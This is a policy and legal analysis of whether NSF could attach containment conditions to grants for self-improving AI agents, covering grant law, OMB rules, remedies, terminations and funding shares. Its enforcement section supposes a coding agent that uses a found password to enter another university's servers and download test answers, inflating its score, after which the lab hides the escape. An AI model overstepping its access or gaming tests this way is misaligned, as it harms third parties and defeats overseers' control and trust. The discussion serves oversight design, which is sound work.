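*South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) upheld a law that withheld 5 percent of certain highway money from states where people under 21 could buy alcohol. The Court said a condition must serve the general welfare, be clear, relate to the purpose of the money and not require the recipient to do something unconstitutional. It found a sufficient connection between the drinking age and safe highways. The connection is much closer for the specimen condition, because the money and the precautions concern the same experiment.

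The Court added that a financial inducement could be so large that it became compulsion. It first struck down a condition on that ground in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012). States that refused to expand Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, stood to lose all their existing Medicaid money, which was more than 10 percent of an average state's budget. A university that rejected the specimen would lose one $600,000 grant.

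The answer could change if NSF put more funding at risk. If a rule made all of a university's NSF awards depend on how one lab ran its agent, a state university could argue that the rule was coercive, like the threat to states' Medicaid funding. Private universities would have more trouble making this argument, since the doctrine mainly protects states.

### The funded project and the university's other speech

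The First Amendment imposes a different limit. Congress had required groups that received money to fight HIV and AIDS to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution, and the Supreme Court struck down that requirement in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). The Court said the government may decide which activities it pays for but may not use the money to control what a recipient says outside the funded program.

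The specimen stays on the permitted side because it applies to running a system with award funds. It doesn't ask the university to hold any view about AI risk. A professor could accept the condition, call it pointless in a newspaper and still comply with it. But a few tempting additions would cause trouble:

- a pledge that the university regards self-improving AI as dangerous
- a ban on criticizing NSF's containment standards
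- a duty to get NSF's permission before publishing an agent's code or a paper about an escape

A limit on publishing agents would probably be the most popular of these measures, since anyone can copy a published agent, but it is also the legally riskiest. In *Board of Trustees of Stanford University v. Sullivan* (1991), a federal judge struck down a clause in a government contract for artificial heart research that restricted the release of preliminary findings. Some appeals courts have also treated computer source code as protected speech. A rule about where an agent runs is easier to defend than a rule about what researchers may publish, even though publication might spread the risk further.

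A neutral condition can still break the law if officials apply it selectively. In *Trump v. Thakur*, researchers challenged the administration's decision to end grants that it associated with diversity programs. The Supreme Court declined to review the case on 16 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026). That left in place a lower court's order protecting one group of researchers. The lower court had found that the government probably discriminated against their viewpoint. Another appeals court had lifted an injunction against the same executive orders, so the law differs across the country. If NSF enforced the specimen condition only against labs whose professors had criticized its AI policy, those professors would have a similar claim.

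### Public comment, paperwork and the approval clause

NSF could probably adopt the specimen without notice-and-comment rulemaking, because the Administrative Procedure Act exempts grants from that procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *The Uniform Grants Regulation* (2026) uses NSF as an example of how far agencies have taken this exemption. NSF has not amended its regulation adopting the Uniform Guidance since December 2014, but it has applied OMB's 2020 and 2024 revisions to its grantees.

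That practice is open to challenge. The Uniform Guidance directs agencies to implement it in codified regulations, and courts often read a reference to a specific law to mean the law as it stood when the reference was made. A judge might therefore hold that NSF formally adopted only the 2013 text. The specimen would mostly avoid this problem because it would be NSF's own term. NSF would still be wise to invite comments, as it did on the harassment term, since universities would quickly find the gaps in a definition like clause 1.

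If NSF made the specimen condition a standard award term, it would need OMB's paperwork clearance for the containment plan, logs, incident reports and approval requests, but not for the duties to block access and have someone ready to stop the agent. NSF could first test the whole condition on a few awards, which would show how long the plans take to write.

The sixth clause may conflict with section 200.308 of the Uniform Guidance, which lists the changes that need an agency's approval, such as a change of scope or of a key person. The section bars agencies from requiring prior approval for other "specific items" unless OMB grants an exception. NSF could argue that "specific items" means items of cost, but a university could reasonably argue that the term covers a change in how an agent trains.

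A simpler way to get the same protection would be for NSF to state in the award that the approved scope is an agent whose model weights stay fixed. Letting the agent train itself would then be a change of scope, which already needs approval. This would work well for the hypothetical lab, whose proposal describes a fixed-weight agent. If a project's whole purpose is self-training, this limit would not work, and NSF would have to settle the precautions before making the award.

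### Who would decide

The NSF director could adopt the specimen as a standard term, since the 1950 act gives the director nearly all of the agency's powers. For a single award, a grants officer could add it to the award notice on a program officer's advice. The act also makes the National Science Board responsible for setting NSF's policies, within the policies set by the President and Congress. A condition on a whole field of computing is arguably such a policy, but NSF has kept announcing major changes since the Board lost its members. A university could raise the Board's absence in court, but it would struggle to show that ordinary award terms need the Board's vote.

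OMB could in practice block any version that applied widely, because it clears the paperwork. It could also refuse an exception for the approval clause. OMB has no particular expertise in AI agents, and would probably judge the specimen by its cost to universities and its fit with the administration's policies.

The President could overrule all of them by ordering NSF to impose the condition or to drop it. This can happen quickly, as when NIH began acting on the pathogen ban two days after the order. An order could not give NSF powers that Congress had withheld, but NSF already has broad authority over its own awards. A future president could quickly cancel the order, so universities might hesitate to build systems around it.

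### Executive Order 14332 and OMB's proposed regulation

Executive Order 14332, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, which President Trump signed on 7 August 2025, has already given the White House a larger role in deciding which projects get money. It requires political appointees to review new funding calls and discretionary awards, those where the agency chooses the recipients. Awards must advance the President's priorities and must not support "initiatives that compromise public safety". The order does not define that phrase, so an appointee could cite it to refuse funding for a self-improving agent, or ignore it and approve the same project.

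The order also told agencies to put a termination-for-convenience clause in discretionary grants, so they could end awards that no longer suited their priorities. Crowell & Moring's *Grant Slam* (2025), another law firm's analysis, read this as an admission that most existing grants gave the government no such power. It is less clear whether this was true of NSF grants, because NSF's general conditions have included a clause about changed priorities since at least November 2020.

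On 29 May 2026, OMB and 41 agencies proposed replacing the Uniform Guidance with a regulation that would make these instructions binding. OMB aimed to bring it into force on 1 October. The public had 45 days to comment, and nearly 49,000 comments had been posted by 8 July. Four of the proposed changes would directly affect a safety condition.

| Subject | What OMB proposed | Consequence for a condition like the specimen |
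|---|---|---|
| Choosing awards | Senior appointees review each discretionary award before it goes out. Peer review is only advisory, and a program's goals must match the administration's priorities | An appointee could insist on containment, or remove it as a burden on AI development |
| Ending awards | An agency may end an award when that is in its interest, judged by priorities at the time of termination | NSF could stop a dangerous project even if the lab had broken no rule |
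| Pausing awards | An agency may suspend work by written order, generally for up to 90 days | NSF could halt the overnight runs while it investigated an escape |
| Later changes | OMB's future amendments take effect at every participating agency without separate rulemaking | OMB could add or abolish a safety term for the whole government at once |

The second and third rows might appeal to someone worried about self-improving agents. NSF now has no simple equivalent of the 90-day pause for an experiment that is risky but follows the rules. But agencies could also use the proposed power on projects that pose no danger. According to Greenberg Traurig, an agency ending a project would have to give the university only a brief summary of its reasons and would not have to offer an internal appeal. The university could sue for money in the Court of Federal Claims, which cannot order the agency to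 restore the grant.

The proposal is also hard to reconcile with clear notice. During argument in *New Jersey v. OMB*, a case about the current termination rule, a federal judge questioned whether an agency's priorities could change after it had made an award. Under OMB's new wording, they could. A lab that accepted OMB's clause would have to guess what a later official might want, whereas under the specimen it would at least know what it had promised.

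It is uncertain whether OMB may write rules that bind universities directly. The proposal relies mainly on a 1990 law that lets OMB lead "the executive branch on financial management matters". The Congressional Research Service noted that this law does not expressly extend to organizations outside the government, and that no federal court seems to have ruled on whether it does. Potomac Law's *Major Overhaul Affecting Federal Grant Recipients* predicts that judges will decide the question independently and describes OMB's position as more contestable than OMB suggests.

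The weakness would be greater for an AI safety term. OMB can plausibly classify a rule on payment requests or audits as financial management, but keeping an agent out of another department's files has little to do with money. A government-wide version of the specimen would therefore have a stronger legal basis if each agency adopted it under its own statute, or if Congress ordered it.

Even so, OMB's proposed regulation could limit what NSF did by itself. Some of its provisions would override any agency regulation that no statute required. NSF would adopt the specimen at its own discretion, so those provisions would override it in any conflict.

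The Association of American Universities, which represents 69 research universities, asked OMB to rewrite the proposal and publish a new draft (AAU, 2026). It objected to political control over scientific decisions, termination based on vague and undefined standards, and reliance on executive orders that courts were still reviewing. It also asked for at least a year to prepare and an exemption for existing awards. Universities would very likely ask for the same delay and exemption under any AI safety condition. The hypothetical lab could reasonably ask for time to set up an isolated machine, but a year's delay would take up a third of its grant period.

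### The bar through 11 December 2026

Congress stopped OMB before the planned start date. Section 157 of the stopgap funding law bars anyone from issuing or finalizing a rule that revises the Uniform Guidance and arises from the May proposal, or a "substantially similar rule", through 11 December 2026. Had OMB issued such a rule before the law passed, it would have had no effect during that period. The Senate approved the stopgap by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and President Trump signed it on 2 September, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026).

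Section 157, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026), forbids a rule that revises the Uniform Guidance, but it does not mention agencies copying parts of OMB's proposal into their own grant policies. NSF's June draft of the GFA did this openly. In August, the American Council on Education (ACE, 2026) asked NSF to pause any revisions that came from the proposal, and NSF removed them in October.

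Other agencies went ahead. Knott's *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026) reported on 5 November that a coalition had raised the issue with Congress. In *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), AIBS, a biologists' association, asked scientists to press for a longer block that would clearly cover agencies as well as OMB.

Congress had not decided by early December. On 20 November, the law firm Steptoe's newsletter *The Topline* (2026) described stalled negotiations and a growing chance of a shutdown. On 3 December, Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported that OMB had sent Congress its requests for another stopgap spending bill, which would run to 31 March 2027. OMB asked Congress to keep existing exceptions to last year's spending terms, but is unlikely to want to prolong a block on its own rule.

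Section 157 could quite possibly lapse by accident because it sets its own expiry date, 11 December. Most temporary provisions in a stopgap expire on the date the law sets for funding, so Congress can renew them by changing that date. Section 157 would still expire unless Congress amended it too. An undated appeal to scientists, *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, warned that none of the proposed funding bills contained the blocking language.

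If the bar lapses, OMB can issue the final rule, although universities would almost certainly sue. If Congress renews the bar until the end of March, the new Congress that meets in January will decide what happens next. Akin expects its Democratic majorities to consider new limits on OMB.

Neither outcome would prevent NSF from adopting the specimen, because Section 157 is about one government-wide rule that does not resemble a containment condition for AI agents. But the dispute affects how universities would receive any new condition. NSF would be asking universities to trust it with approval over experiments while they were asking Congress to limit the government's power over grants.

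### Objections and replies

Universities would probably complain first about vague terms, as they did about NSF's draft research security rules. The scope of clause 1 is just as unclear. Some vagueness may be constitutional. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to make an arts agency consider "general standards of decency", and said that imprecise standards matter less when the government is giving out money than when it is punishing people. But a vague condition could work badly even if it is lawful, so NSF should decide award by award which projects are covered, and answer in writing when a lab asks whether a change in its plans would bring it under the condition.

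Delay is the more serious practical objection. NSF is short of staff, and few of its grants officers could judge a containment plan. If NSF took the 90 days that the biology policy gives its national reviewers, a lab would lose 8 percent of its time on a three-year grant. To limit the delay, NSF could let a plan take effect after 15 business days unless it objects. Some plans would then go through unread, but the university would still have to write a plan and follow it. For most projects, the written commitment probably matters more than the review.

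A related objection is that researchers will leave for companies, where NSF's conditions do not apply. This is difficult to test because higher pay and more computing power already draw AI researchers to industry. The specimen would add a small burden by comparison. A lab would need an isolated machine, some storage and a few hours to write the plan, and a careful lab would do much of this anyway. But a ban on self-improving agents, or a long wait for permission, might push the most ambitious students out of universities, leaving NSF with less knowledge of the work and no influence over it. This is a good reason to keep the approval clause narrow and let labs start with code changes on an isolated machine.

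The hardest objection to answer is that officials might use the condition against universities or researchers they dislike. They could find fault with one lab's logs and overlook another's, or delay a student's request to let an agent retrain itself until the student had graduated. Since 2025 NSF has ended awards that did not match its priorities, which makes this concern plausible. First Amendment claims like those in *Trump v. Thakur* offer some protection, but a researcher would have to prove that officials acted because of her viewpoint, and the project might be over by then.

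Careful drafting can reduce this risk. NSF could publish the standards for a containment plan, give written reasons for any refusal, and report the number of approvals and refusals each year to help outsiders spot a pattern. It could also let technical staff decide without sign-off from an appointee, but Executive Order 14332 makes this difficult because appointees already review discretionary awards. A condition that tells a lab what to do and leaves little for an official to decide is therefore less open to abuse than one that depends on permission. By that measure, the logging and stopping clauses are the least open to abuse, and the self-training clause is the most.

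Supporters of the specimen can also point out that officials already have, or may soon have, much broader ways to stop a project. If OMB's regulation takes effect, an agency could end the hypothetical lab's grant for almost any reason it could summarize briefly, so a duty to keep logs would add very little to a hostile official's power. If Congress blocks the regulation for good, the approval clause would be one of the more discretionary powers left in an NSF award, and NSF would have more reason to drop it and rely on the scope of the award instead.

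## Detecting and punishing a breach

Suppose NSF puts the specimen condition in the hypothetical lab's award. On the 150th night of the grant, the coding agent finds a password that someone in another department left in a shared folder. It logs in to two servers at a different university and downloads a file with answers to some of its test problems, and its score jumps. In the morning the student finds the cause in the log, deletes the new version and blocks the connection. The professor has a paper due, decides that the agent did no harm, and tells nobody outside the lab.

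The lab has broken the condition twice. The agent went beyond its containment plan, and the lab did not notify NSF within five business days. Without that condition, NSF would struggle to identify any breach unless the proposal had promised to contain the agent.

### Who would find out

The first annual report is due about four months after the escape. NSF's form has a heading for changes and problems, where the professor could describe what happened. By submitting the report, the professor certifies that its statements are "true and complete", and NSF warns that omissions can lead to prosecution. But the routine checks mainly catch overdue reports, which hold up extensions and new money. A report that leaves out an escape looks like any other report of good progress.

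The program officer would have little time to check whether a grantee had complied. NSF makes about 5,800 research grants a year, each lasting about three years, so roughly 17,000 are running at once, not counting fellowships, education projects and large facilities. About 1,700 people worked at NSF in early 2025. The later fall to 65 percent of that number would leave around 1,100, and only some of them oversee grants. NSF can make site visits, but staff would need a reason to choose a $600,000 grant from so many.

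Universities also arrange yearly audits of their federal money. An auditor might ask whether the commercial model's fees were properly charged to the grant, but would have no reason to read the agent's logs. NSF makes universities keep all records "pertinent" to an award for three years after it closes financially. That would probably cover the logs, but only the specimen would require the lab to create them.

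The other university is the most likely to notice. Its security staff could trace the strange login to the campus cluster and write to that campus's security office, which would find the student's account within hours. Unless someone in that office knew that NSF funded the work and that the award required a report, the matter could end with a warning to the student.

The student could also report it to NSF's Inspector General, who takes complaints online, by post and on an anonymous phone line. A federal statute (41 U.S.C. § 4712) protects employees of grant recipients who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public safety, though a university might dispute whether a doctoral student on a stipend is an employee. Even if the statute protected her, she might still need a new thesis adviser. *Misconduct in Science and Engineering* (NSF, 1991) made retaliation against a good-faith whistleblower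 a form of misconduct. All the letters NSF received on the proposal objected that retaliation was a separate problem. NSF adopted the rule anyway, then dropped it in 2002.

If the complaint reached the Inspector General's office, it would compete with cases the office is better equipped to handle. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) describes investigations into misused NSF funds and false statements. NSF made 70 findings of plagiarism between fiscal 2012 and 2016, or 14 a year, which gives some idea of the office's caseload, although investigators open more cases than end in a finding.

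NSF's Office of Inspector General had $24.41 million in fiscal 2024, and NSF requested $18 million for it in fiscal 2026. That request would also have cut NSF's budget for operations and award management by 20.8 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. Congress gave NSF as a whole far more than the administration wanted, but inspectors general across the government are doing less. *Oversight diminished*, by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the civil service, describes a sharp decline in a single year.

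The Inspector General reports to the National Science Board and Congress. In April 2026, NSF had to redirect its response to the Inspector General's latest report because the Board was not fully constituted (NSF, 2026). The Board has since lost all its members.

### The remedies and how NSF applies them

Section 200.339 of the Uniform Guidance (eCFR, *Remedies for noncompliance*) lets an agency respond to a breach with extra conditions. The agency may go further only if it determines that those conditions cannot fix the problem. The table lists the remedies roughly in order of severity.

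| Remedy | Legal basis | What it could mean for the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Extra conditions | 2 CFR 200.208 and 200.339 | NSF must approve any change to the agent's network access |
| Withheld payments | 2 CFR 200.339(a) | The university pays the student itself until the lab restores containment |
| Disallowed costs | 2 CFR 200.339(b) | The university bears the cost of the runs that broke the condition |
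| Suspension | 2 CFR 200.339(c) | NSF's support stops, normally for up to 60 days |
| Termination | 2 CFR 200.339(c) and 200.340 | The university loses about $400,000 if the grant ends after one year |
| No further funding for the project | 2 CFR 200.339(e) | The professor cannot get a renewal |
| Debarment | 2 CFR Part 180 | The professor or the university cannot receive new federal awards for a fixed period |
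| False Claims Act suit | 31 U.S.C. 3729–3733 | The defendant owes up to three times the government's loss, plus penalties |

NSF sets out its own procedure in *Award Administration Disputes and Misconduct*, the last chapter of the PAPPG. A grants officer normally writes to the university, describes the problem and allows 30 days for a reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the officer can suspend all or part of the award, usually for no more than 60 days, and then terminate it. On that schedule, the lab would have about three months to comply before losing the grant, and the agent could keep running for 30 more nights before NSF's money stopped.

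NSF can skip these steps and suspend or terminate an award immediately, without notice, when it believes this is reasonable "to protect the interests of the government". That would seem to cover an AI agent that was still breaking into other people's servers, but probably not an escape that ended months earlier.

Another weakness of suspension is that it withholds federal support but does not order anyone to stop an experiment, so the lab could continue the overnight runs if the university paid for them itself. The specimen covers only work that award funds support, so it would no longer apply to those runs, and the agent could have fewer restrictions than before. NSF would do better to start by adding a condition that halts the runs until an outside specialist has tested the lab's containment. The university would have a reason to accept because it would keep the grant.

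A university can contest a termination by requesting a review within 30 days, a deadline NSF doesn't extend. The request must offer new information or identify an error of fact, policy or procedure. Officials who had no part in the original decision report within another 30 days, and a division director then makes a final decision, normally within 15 days. The termination stays in effect throughout. eCFR's *Opportunities to object, hearings, and appeals*, part of the Uniform Guidance, requires agencies to let recipients object to any remedy for noncompliance, but NSF's review procedure covers only disallowed costs, terminations and final settlements. A lab that objected to an extra condition or a suspension would have to rely on the general right in the Uniform Guidance.

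Termination for a breach can also hurt a university's chances of winning other grants. Under eCFR's *Termination*, an agency that ends an award early for a material failure to comply must report the termination in SAM.gov, the federal database of award recipients, once the university has exhausted its chances to object. Other agencies can see the report when they assess the university's applications.

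Debarment applies across the federal government. The rules allow it for a violation serious enough to affect the integrity of a federal program, such as a willful failure to carry out an agreement. It generally lasts no more than three years, according to OpenGrants. One concealed escape would be weak grounds for debarring a large university, but a professor who concealed several and told the student to delete the logs would be at much greater risk of debarment.

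For the escape as described, NSF would most likely send a letter and impose some extra conditions. The agent did no obvious damage, the lab stopped it within hours, and NSF would want to save a project it had chosen to fund.

### When the report is false

Failing to report the escape could cost the lab more than the escape itself. The False Claims Act applies to anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money or a false statement material to such a claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth, so the professor could not avoid liability by choosing not to read the logs.

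If the annual report states that every run stayed within the containment plan, and the university then draws the next $50,000, that would be a fairly clear false statement. The case is harder if the report leaves the escape out, because the government would have to show that the omission made the report misleading and that the truth would have mattered to NSF's decision to pay.

In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court set a demanding standard for proving that a breach was material to payment under the False Claims Act. If an agency usually keeps paying after it learns of a particular kind of breach, a court will probably conclude that the breach was not material. The biology policy tries to prevent this argument by making universities agree in advance that compliance is material to payment. NSF could add the same sentence to the specimen, but courts would give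 it little weight if NSF routinely ignored breaches.

A private person can bring a False Claims Act suit on the government's behalf and generally keeps 15 to 30 percent of the proceeds, so the student would have a financial reason to come forward. But in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), the Supreme Court held that private plaintiffs cannot use the act to sue a state agency. Most courts extend that protection to state universities, although the professor could still face a suit.

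If a court treated all the money from the grant's first year as lost, triple damages would come to $600,000, as much as the whole award. The court would more likely count only part of that money, because NSF got research in return. Federal prosecutors pursue individual academics for modest sums. The Inspector General's report links to a Justice Department announcement that a professor in Raleigh had agreed to pay $152,500 to resolve allegations about a false NSF grant.

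### Why an unsafe experiment is not research misconduct

NSF's *Research Misconduct* regulation, in force since 2002, covers only fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, so a professor who releases a program onto other people's computers does not commit research misconduct by doing so. A finding also requires that the conduct depart significantly from the field's accepted practices, that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and that the evidence makes misconduct more likely than not. "Recklessly" describes how someone came to misrepresent the research, not how dangerously they ran the experiment.

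NSF's definition of misconduct used to be wider. The agency first defined the term in July 1987, according to an old letter from NSF to people involved in misconduct cases. The LSU Law Center's *Scientific Misconduct* quotes an early version that also counted a "material failure" to follow federal rules protecting researchers, human subjects or the public. In May 1991, NSF deleted this clause and another on legal requirements because the Public Health Service, NIH's parent agency, wanted the two definitions to match.

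The 1991 version of NSF's misconduct rules still covered any "serious deviation from accepted practices". That phrase might have applied to running an uncontained AI agent. One university or association worried that it could also be used to punish people for holding outdated or unpopular theories, and NSF replied that scholarly disagreement could never count as misconduct. NSF removed the phrase in 2002, when it adopted a government-wide misconduct policy that the White House had issued in December 2000.

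Even the 1987 wording would not have settled the lab's case, since it depended on breaking a federal safety requirement and none exists for self-improving agents. NSF could not easily widen the definition again without departing from the government-wide policy, and doing so would achieve little. A university that wants NSF to defer its own investigation has 90 days for an initial inquiry and 180 for a full investigation, and the lab's overnight runs could continue for those nine months. The investigators would also have to identify accepted practices for containing such agents, and the field has hardly begun to agree on any.

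The misconduct rules do apply if the escape affects the results. If the professor published that night's score and left out how the agent got it, the omission could be falsification. The student removed that risk by deleting the version, so the lab could still publish an honest paper despite a serious safety breach.

Once a misconduct inquiry has begun, NSF expects a university to tell the Inspector General promptly if it finds that public health or safety is at risk or that research should stop. NSF may restrict particular research activities while an investigation continues, and it considers the effect on public welfare when choosing a penalty. An allegation of faked data could therefore give NSF a way to stop a dangerous experiment, even though the danger alone would not have been grounds for a misconduct case.

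### Awards that ended over danger

There seems to be no public record of NSF suspending or ending an award because the experiment itself was dangerous. NSF has refused in advance to fund some pathogen research, and it has terms for removing project leaders who harass people. But the closest precedents for stopping dangerous work midway come from NIH.

In the early 1980s, NIH cut off a grant to the Institute for Behavioral Research, a laboratory in Silver Spring, Maryland, over its treatment of monkeys. An appeals board found that the evidence did not support some of NIH's reasons, but still concluded that the laboratory had materially failed to comply with federal requirements, partly because it had not made facility improvements that NIH had reasonably demanded.

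A National Institutes of Health (NIH) award to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, paid for work on bat coronaviruses at a laboratory in Wuhan, China. It required EcoHealth to notify NIH immediately if an altered virus grew much faster than the original. Federal officials concluded that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly and had filed an annual report almost two years late. EcoHealth disputed the charge about the experiment. The Department of Health and Human Services suspended it from federal funding in May 2024 and debarred it in January 2025 for five years, exceeding the usual three-year limit.

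NIH had tried to end the same EcoHealth grant in April 2020, amid political pressure over the origin of the pandemic. The department's inspector general later found that termination improper, because NIH had not given a valid reason or told EcoHealth how to appeal. The later action stood. It was based on specific award terms and a record of what EcoHealth had and had not reported, but it came years after the experiment.

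### The terminations of 2025

NSF can end awards quickly when it does not have to prove a breach, as it did in 2025. By 23 April, five days after its statement of priorities, it had issued 406 terminations. Courts later restored some awards. Counts differ, but most put the year's total above 1,500 terminations, with roughly $1 billion at stake. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration terminated billions of dollars in grants across the government.

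NSF ended these awards under the provision that lets an agency terminate an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities", and it accused few of the researchers of wrongdoing. It applied the provision mainly to projects on diversity and on misinformation. NSF's general conditions already contained such a clause, so universities had agreed to it when they accepted the awards.

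In October 2026, FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* described internal messages that Democracy Forward, a legal group that often sues the administration, obtained through a records request. The messages center on Zachary Terrell, who worked at NSF with DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting initiative. On 19 May 2025 he wrote that the White House had just sent him a list of misinformation grants "that should be terminated". In April an NSF official had reported that a DOGE representative had picked out 500 awards and that 782 more were under review. Another official noticed that one list contained many awards from programs that Congress had ordered NSF to run.

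Terrell also forwarded a list from the Florida governor's office. NSF staff found that 10 of the 12 NSF awards on it had already ended. At a hearing in July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had denied that the White House was involved in choosing which proposals NSF funds. A White House spokesperson told FedScoop that Kratsios had been speaking only for his own office.

The messages are strong evidence that people outside NSF's scientific staff chose particular grants to end, though they don't show how many awards ended because of these lists, and some of the records are redacted. The messages FedScoop quotes contain no assessment of the research itself.

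### What the courts allowed

Universities and researchers sued, and much depended on which court could hear their claims. In *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, a district judge had ruled NIH's terminations unlawful. On 21 August 2025, the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to pause the part of his order that restored about $783 million in grants. The majority thought claims over terminated grants probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, where a university can generally win only money. A different 5–4 majority left in place his ruling against the internal guidance behind the terminations. Justice Amy Coney Barrett was the only member of both majorities.

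The cases against NSF split in a similar way. In August 2025, a federal judge in New York refused a request from 16 states to block NSF's terminations. In September, a judge in Washington, D.C., refused a request from a group led by the American Association of Physics Teachers, again largely because the claims seemed to belong in the Court of Federal Claims.

Researchers at the University of California did better in *Thakur* because they claimed that the government had penalized their viewpoint. In June 2025 the judge ordered NSF to restore their grants. At the end of July, NSF suspended about 300 awards at UCLA, worth $108 million, citing antisemitism and discrimination on campus. The judge ordered NSF to restore those too, rejecting its argument that her June order covered terminations but not suspensions.

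### What this means for ending a grant over safety

These rulings would help NSF if it had to stop a dangerous agent quickly. A university that challenged the decision would probably have to sue for money in the Court of Federal Claims, and the grant would stay closed in the meantime. NSF might owe the university money if the decision was wrong, but a judge would be unlikely to order it to resume paying for the overnight runs.

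NSF could end the hypothetical lab's grant by declaring that uncontained agents no longer fit its priorities, which would be fast and would not require proof of the escape. Or it could cite the broken condition, give the lab 30 days to respond and rely on the logs. This would take longer, but the university would have much less to dispute because a court could compare the plan with what the agent did. Researchers at other universities could also learn from the reason for the termination.

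The priorities route may become less available, at least on paper, because the October draft of the GFA no longer lists it. But FASEB (2026) pointed out that the Uniform Guidance still permits this route if the award's terms include it. OMB's proposed rule would widen that power. The October draft would make written notice and a chance to correct a problem standard practice, but NSF could still act immediately in the government's interest, which the draft does not define. The Chief Science Officer, whose approval NSF already needs before making an award, would decide appeals against terminations.

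FASEB, a leading critic of the 2025 terminations, accepts that danger can justify ending an award without notice. In its November letter, it asks NSF to reserve such terminations for documented emergencies and gives "threats to safety" as its first example. Universities will probably still resist any new condition. Neely reported in September that FASEB wanted NSF to limit mid-award terminations to rare, clearly defined circumstances, and a containment term would add one more. But FASEB objects to undefined grounds and weak appeals, and NSF could meet much of that objection in the wording of the condition.

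Distrust would do more damage to reporting. After 2025, the American Association of University Professors' *Guide for NSF Grant Terminations* advised researchers to consult their university's research office before answering NSF, because a first response might limit their later options. That is sensible advice for someone whose grant is under threat, but it would also encourage the hypothetical professor to say nothing for as long as possible. A rule with a five-day deadline cannot work if researchers believe that reporting will get their lab closed.

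Pilots who report an unintentional violation of aviation rules within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can generally avoid a fine or the suspension of their license. NSF could offer something comparable by promising not to end an award solely because of an escape the lab reported on time, while keeping every remedy against a lab that hid one. The promise would have to be a term of the award, because NSF's policy changed so quickly in April 2025 that researchers would have little reason to rely on a director's assurance.

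## How much of this research NSF's conditions can reach

A promise not to punish honest reporting would help only the labs that must report to NSF. The number of such labs depends on how much research on self-improving agents NSF funds, and there is no official figure for that funding. The closest available measure is NSF's share of all university computing research.

### NSF's share of academic computing

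NSF's statistics office, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), asks every US university that spends at least $150,000 a year on research where the money came from. It surveyed 925 institutions for fiscal 2024, and 95 percent replied, according to NCSES's *Higher Education Research and Development (HERD) Survey* (2025). The table combines NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population* and *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures*, which both leave out institutions that spend less than $1 million a year on research.

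| Who paid for academic computer science, fiscal 2024 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | $1,151 million | 29% |
| NSF | $910 million | 23% |
| Other federal agencies | $536 million | 14% |
| Universities' own funds | $857 million | 22% |
| Business | $188 million | 5% |
| Nonprofit organizations | $110 million | 3% |
| State and local government, and others | $204 million | 5% |

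NSF paid for 35 percent of the federally funded work and 23 percent of the total. The Defense Department paid for more, but a fifth of its money, $228 million, went to Johns Hopkins University, which runs a large military engineering laboratory. The Defense Department spent $923 million at all other universities, about as much as NSF spent nationwide. The two agencies probably provide about equal funding to a typical computer science department.

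These shares depend on what counts as computer science. Some research on AI agents takes place in electrical engineering departments, where NSF paid for only 13 percent of the work. NCSES's *Federal obligations for research performed at higher education institutions*, which uses federal agencies' own records, puts federal commitments to computer science research at universities at $1.4 billion in fiscal 2024, compared with the $2.6 billion that universities reported spending. The federal figure is smaller partly because it covers money that agencies promised that year and leaves out development work.

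Professors often combine several grants, so NSF may help fund a much larger share of computing projects than its 23 percent share of the money. A condition that applied to any project with some NSF money could therefore reach further than the table suggests.

The fiscal 2024 survey predates the terminations of 2025, and newer results have begun to appear. Virginia Commonwealth University announced its fiscal 2025 total on 2 December 2026, in VCU News' *VCU climbs to No. 42 among public universities*. NSF has also been making fewer awards. With nine days left in fiscal 2026, it was more than $1 billion behind on grants, according to Quinn's *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (2026). Since new terms apply mainly to new awards, any safety condition would reach less research in a year when NSF makes fewer grants.

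### Companies and the wider field

Universities do only a small part of AI research. NSF spent $636 million on AI in fiscal 2024. Meta reported spending about $44 billion on research and development in calendar 2024, nearly 70 times as much. The comparison is rough because Meta's figure includes virtual reality and ordinary product work, but it also leaves out every other company.

The gap between corporate and government research spending is growing. IT-Online's *Digital firms drive surge in business R&D* (2026) reported figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on 60 of the world's largest corporate research spenders. After adjusting for inflation, their spending rose 13.9 percent in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, and spending by the software and computer services companies among them rose 23 percent. Nvidia, Meta and Samsung Electronics had the fastest growth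 before adjusting for inflation. The US government's research budget fell 7.8 percent in 2025.

There appears to be no published count of who funds research on self-improving agents. Of the three systems described at the start of this report, the Darwin Gödel Machine came from the University of British Columbia, Canada's Vector Institute and Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo. The playbook system came from Stanford, the University of California, Berkeley, and SambaNova, which makes AI chips. The self-adapting language model came from MIT. These three papers were chosen as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate each funder's share of the research, and an author's employer may not be the funder.

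Counting the funders that researchers thank in their papers would be a better test, but it would still miss much company research, because companies rarely name a funder for their own work and publish only some of it. A paper that thanks NSF may have used the grant for one student's stipend and a company's donated computing for the experiments. The count would show how often NSF has some connection to published research, which is probably an upper limit on its reach.

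### Ways round a condition

The hypothetical lab could most easily avoid the specimen condition by paying for the overnight runs with other money. In fiscal 2024, universities spent almost as much of their own money on computer science as NSF did, although some of that money supplemented federal projects.

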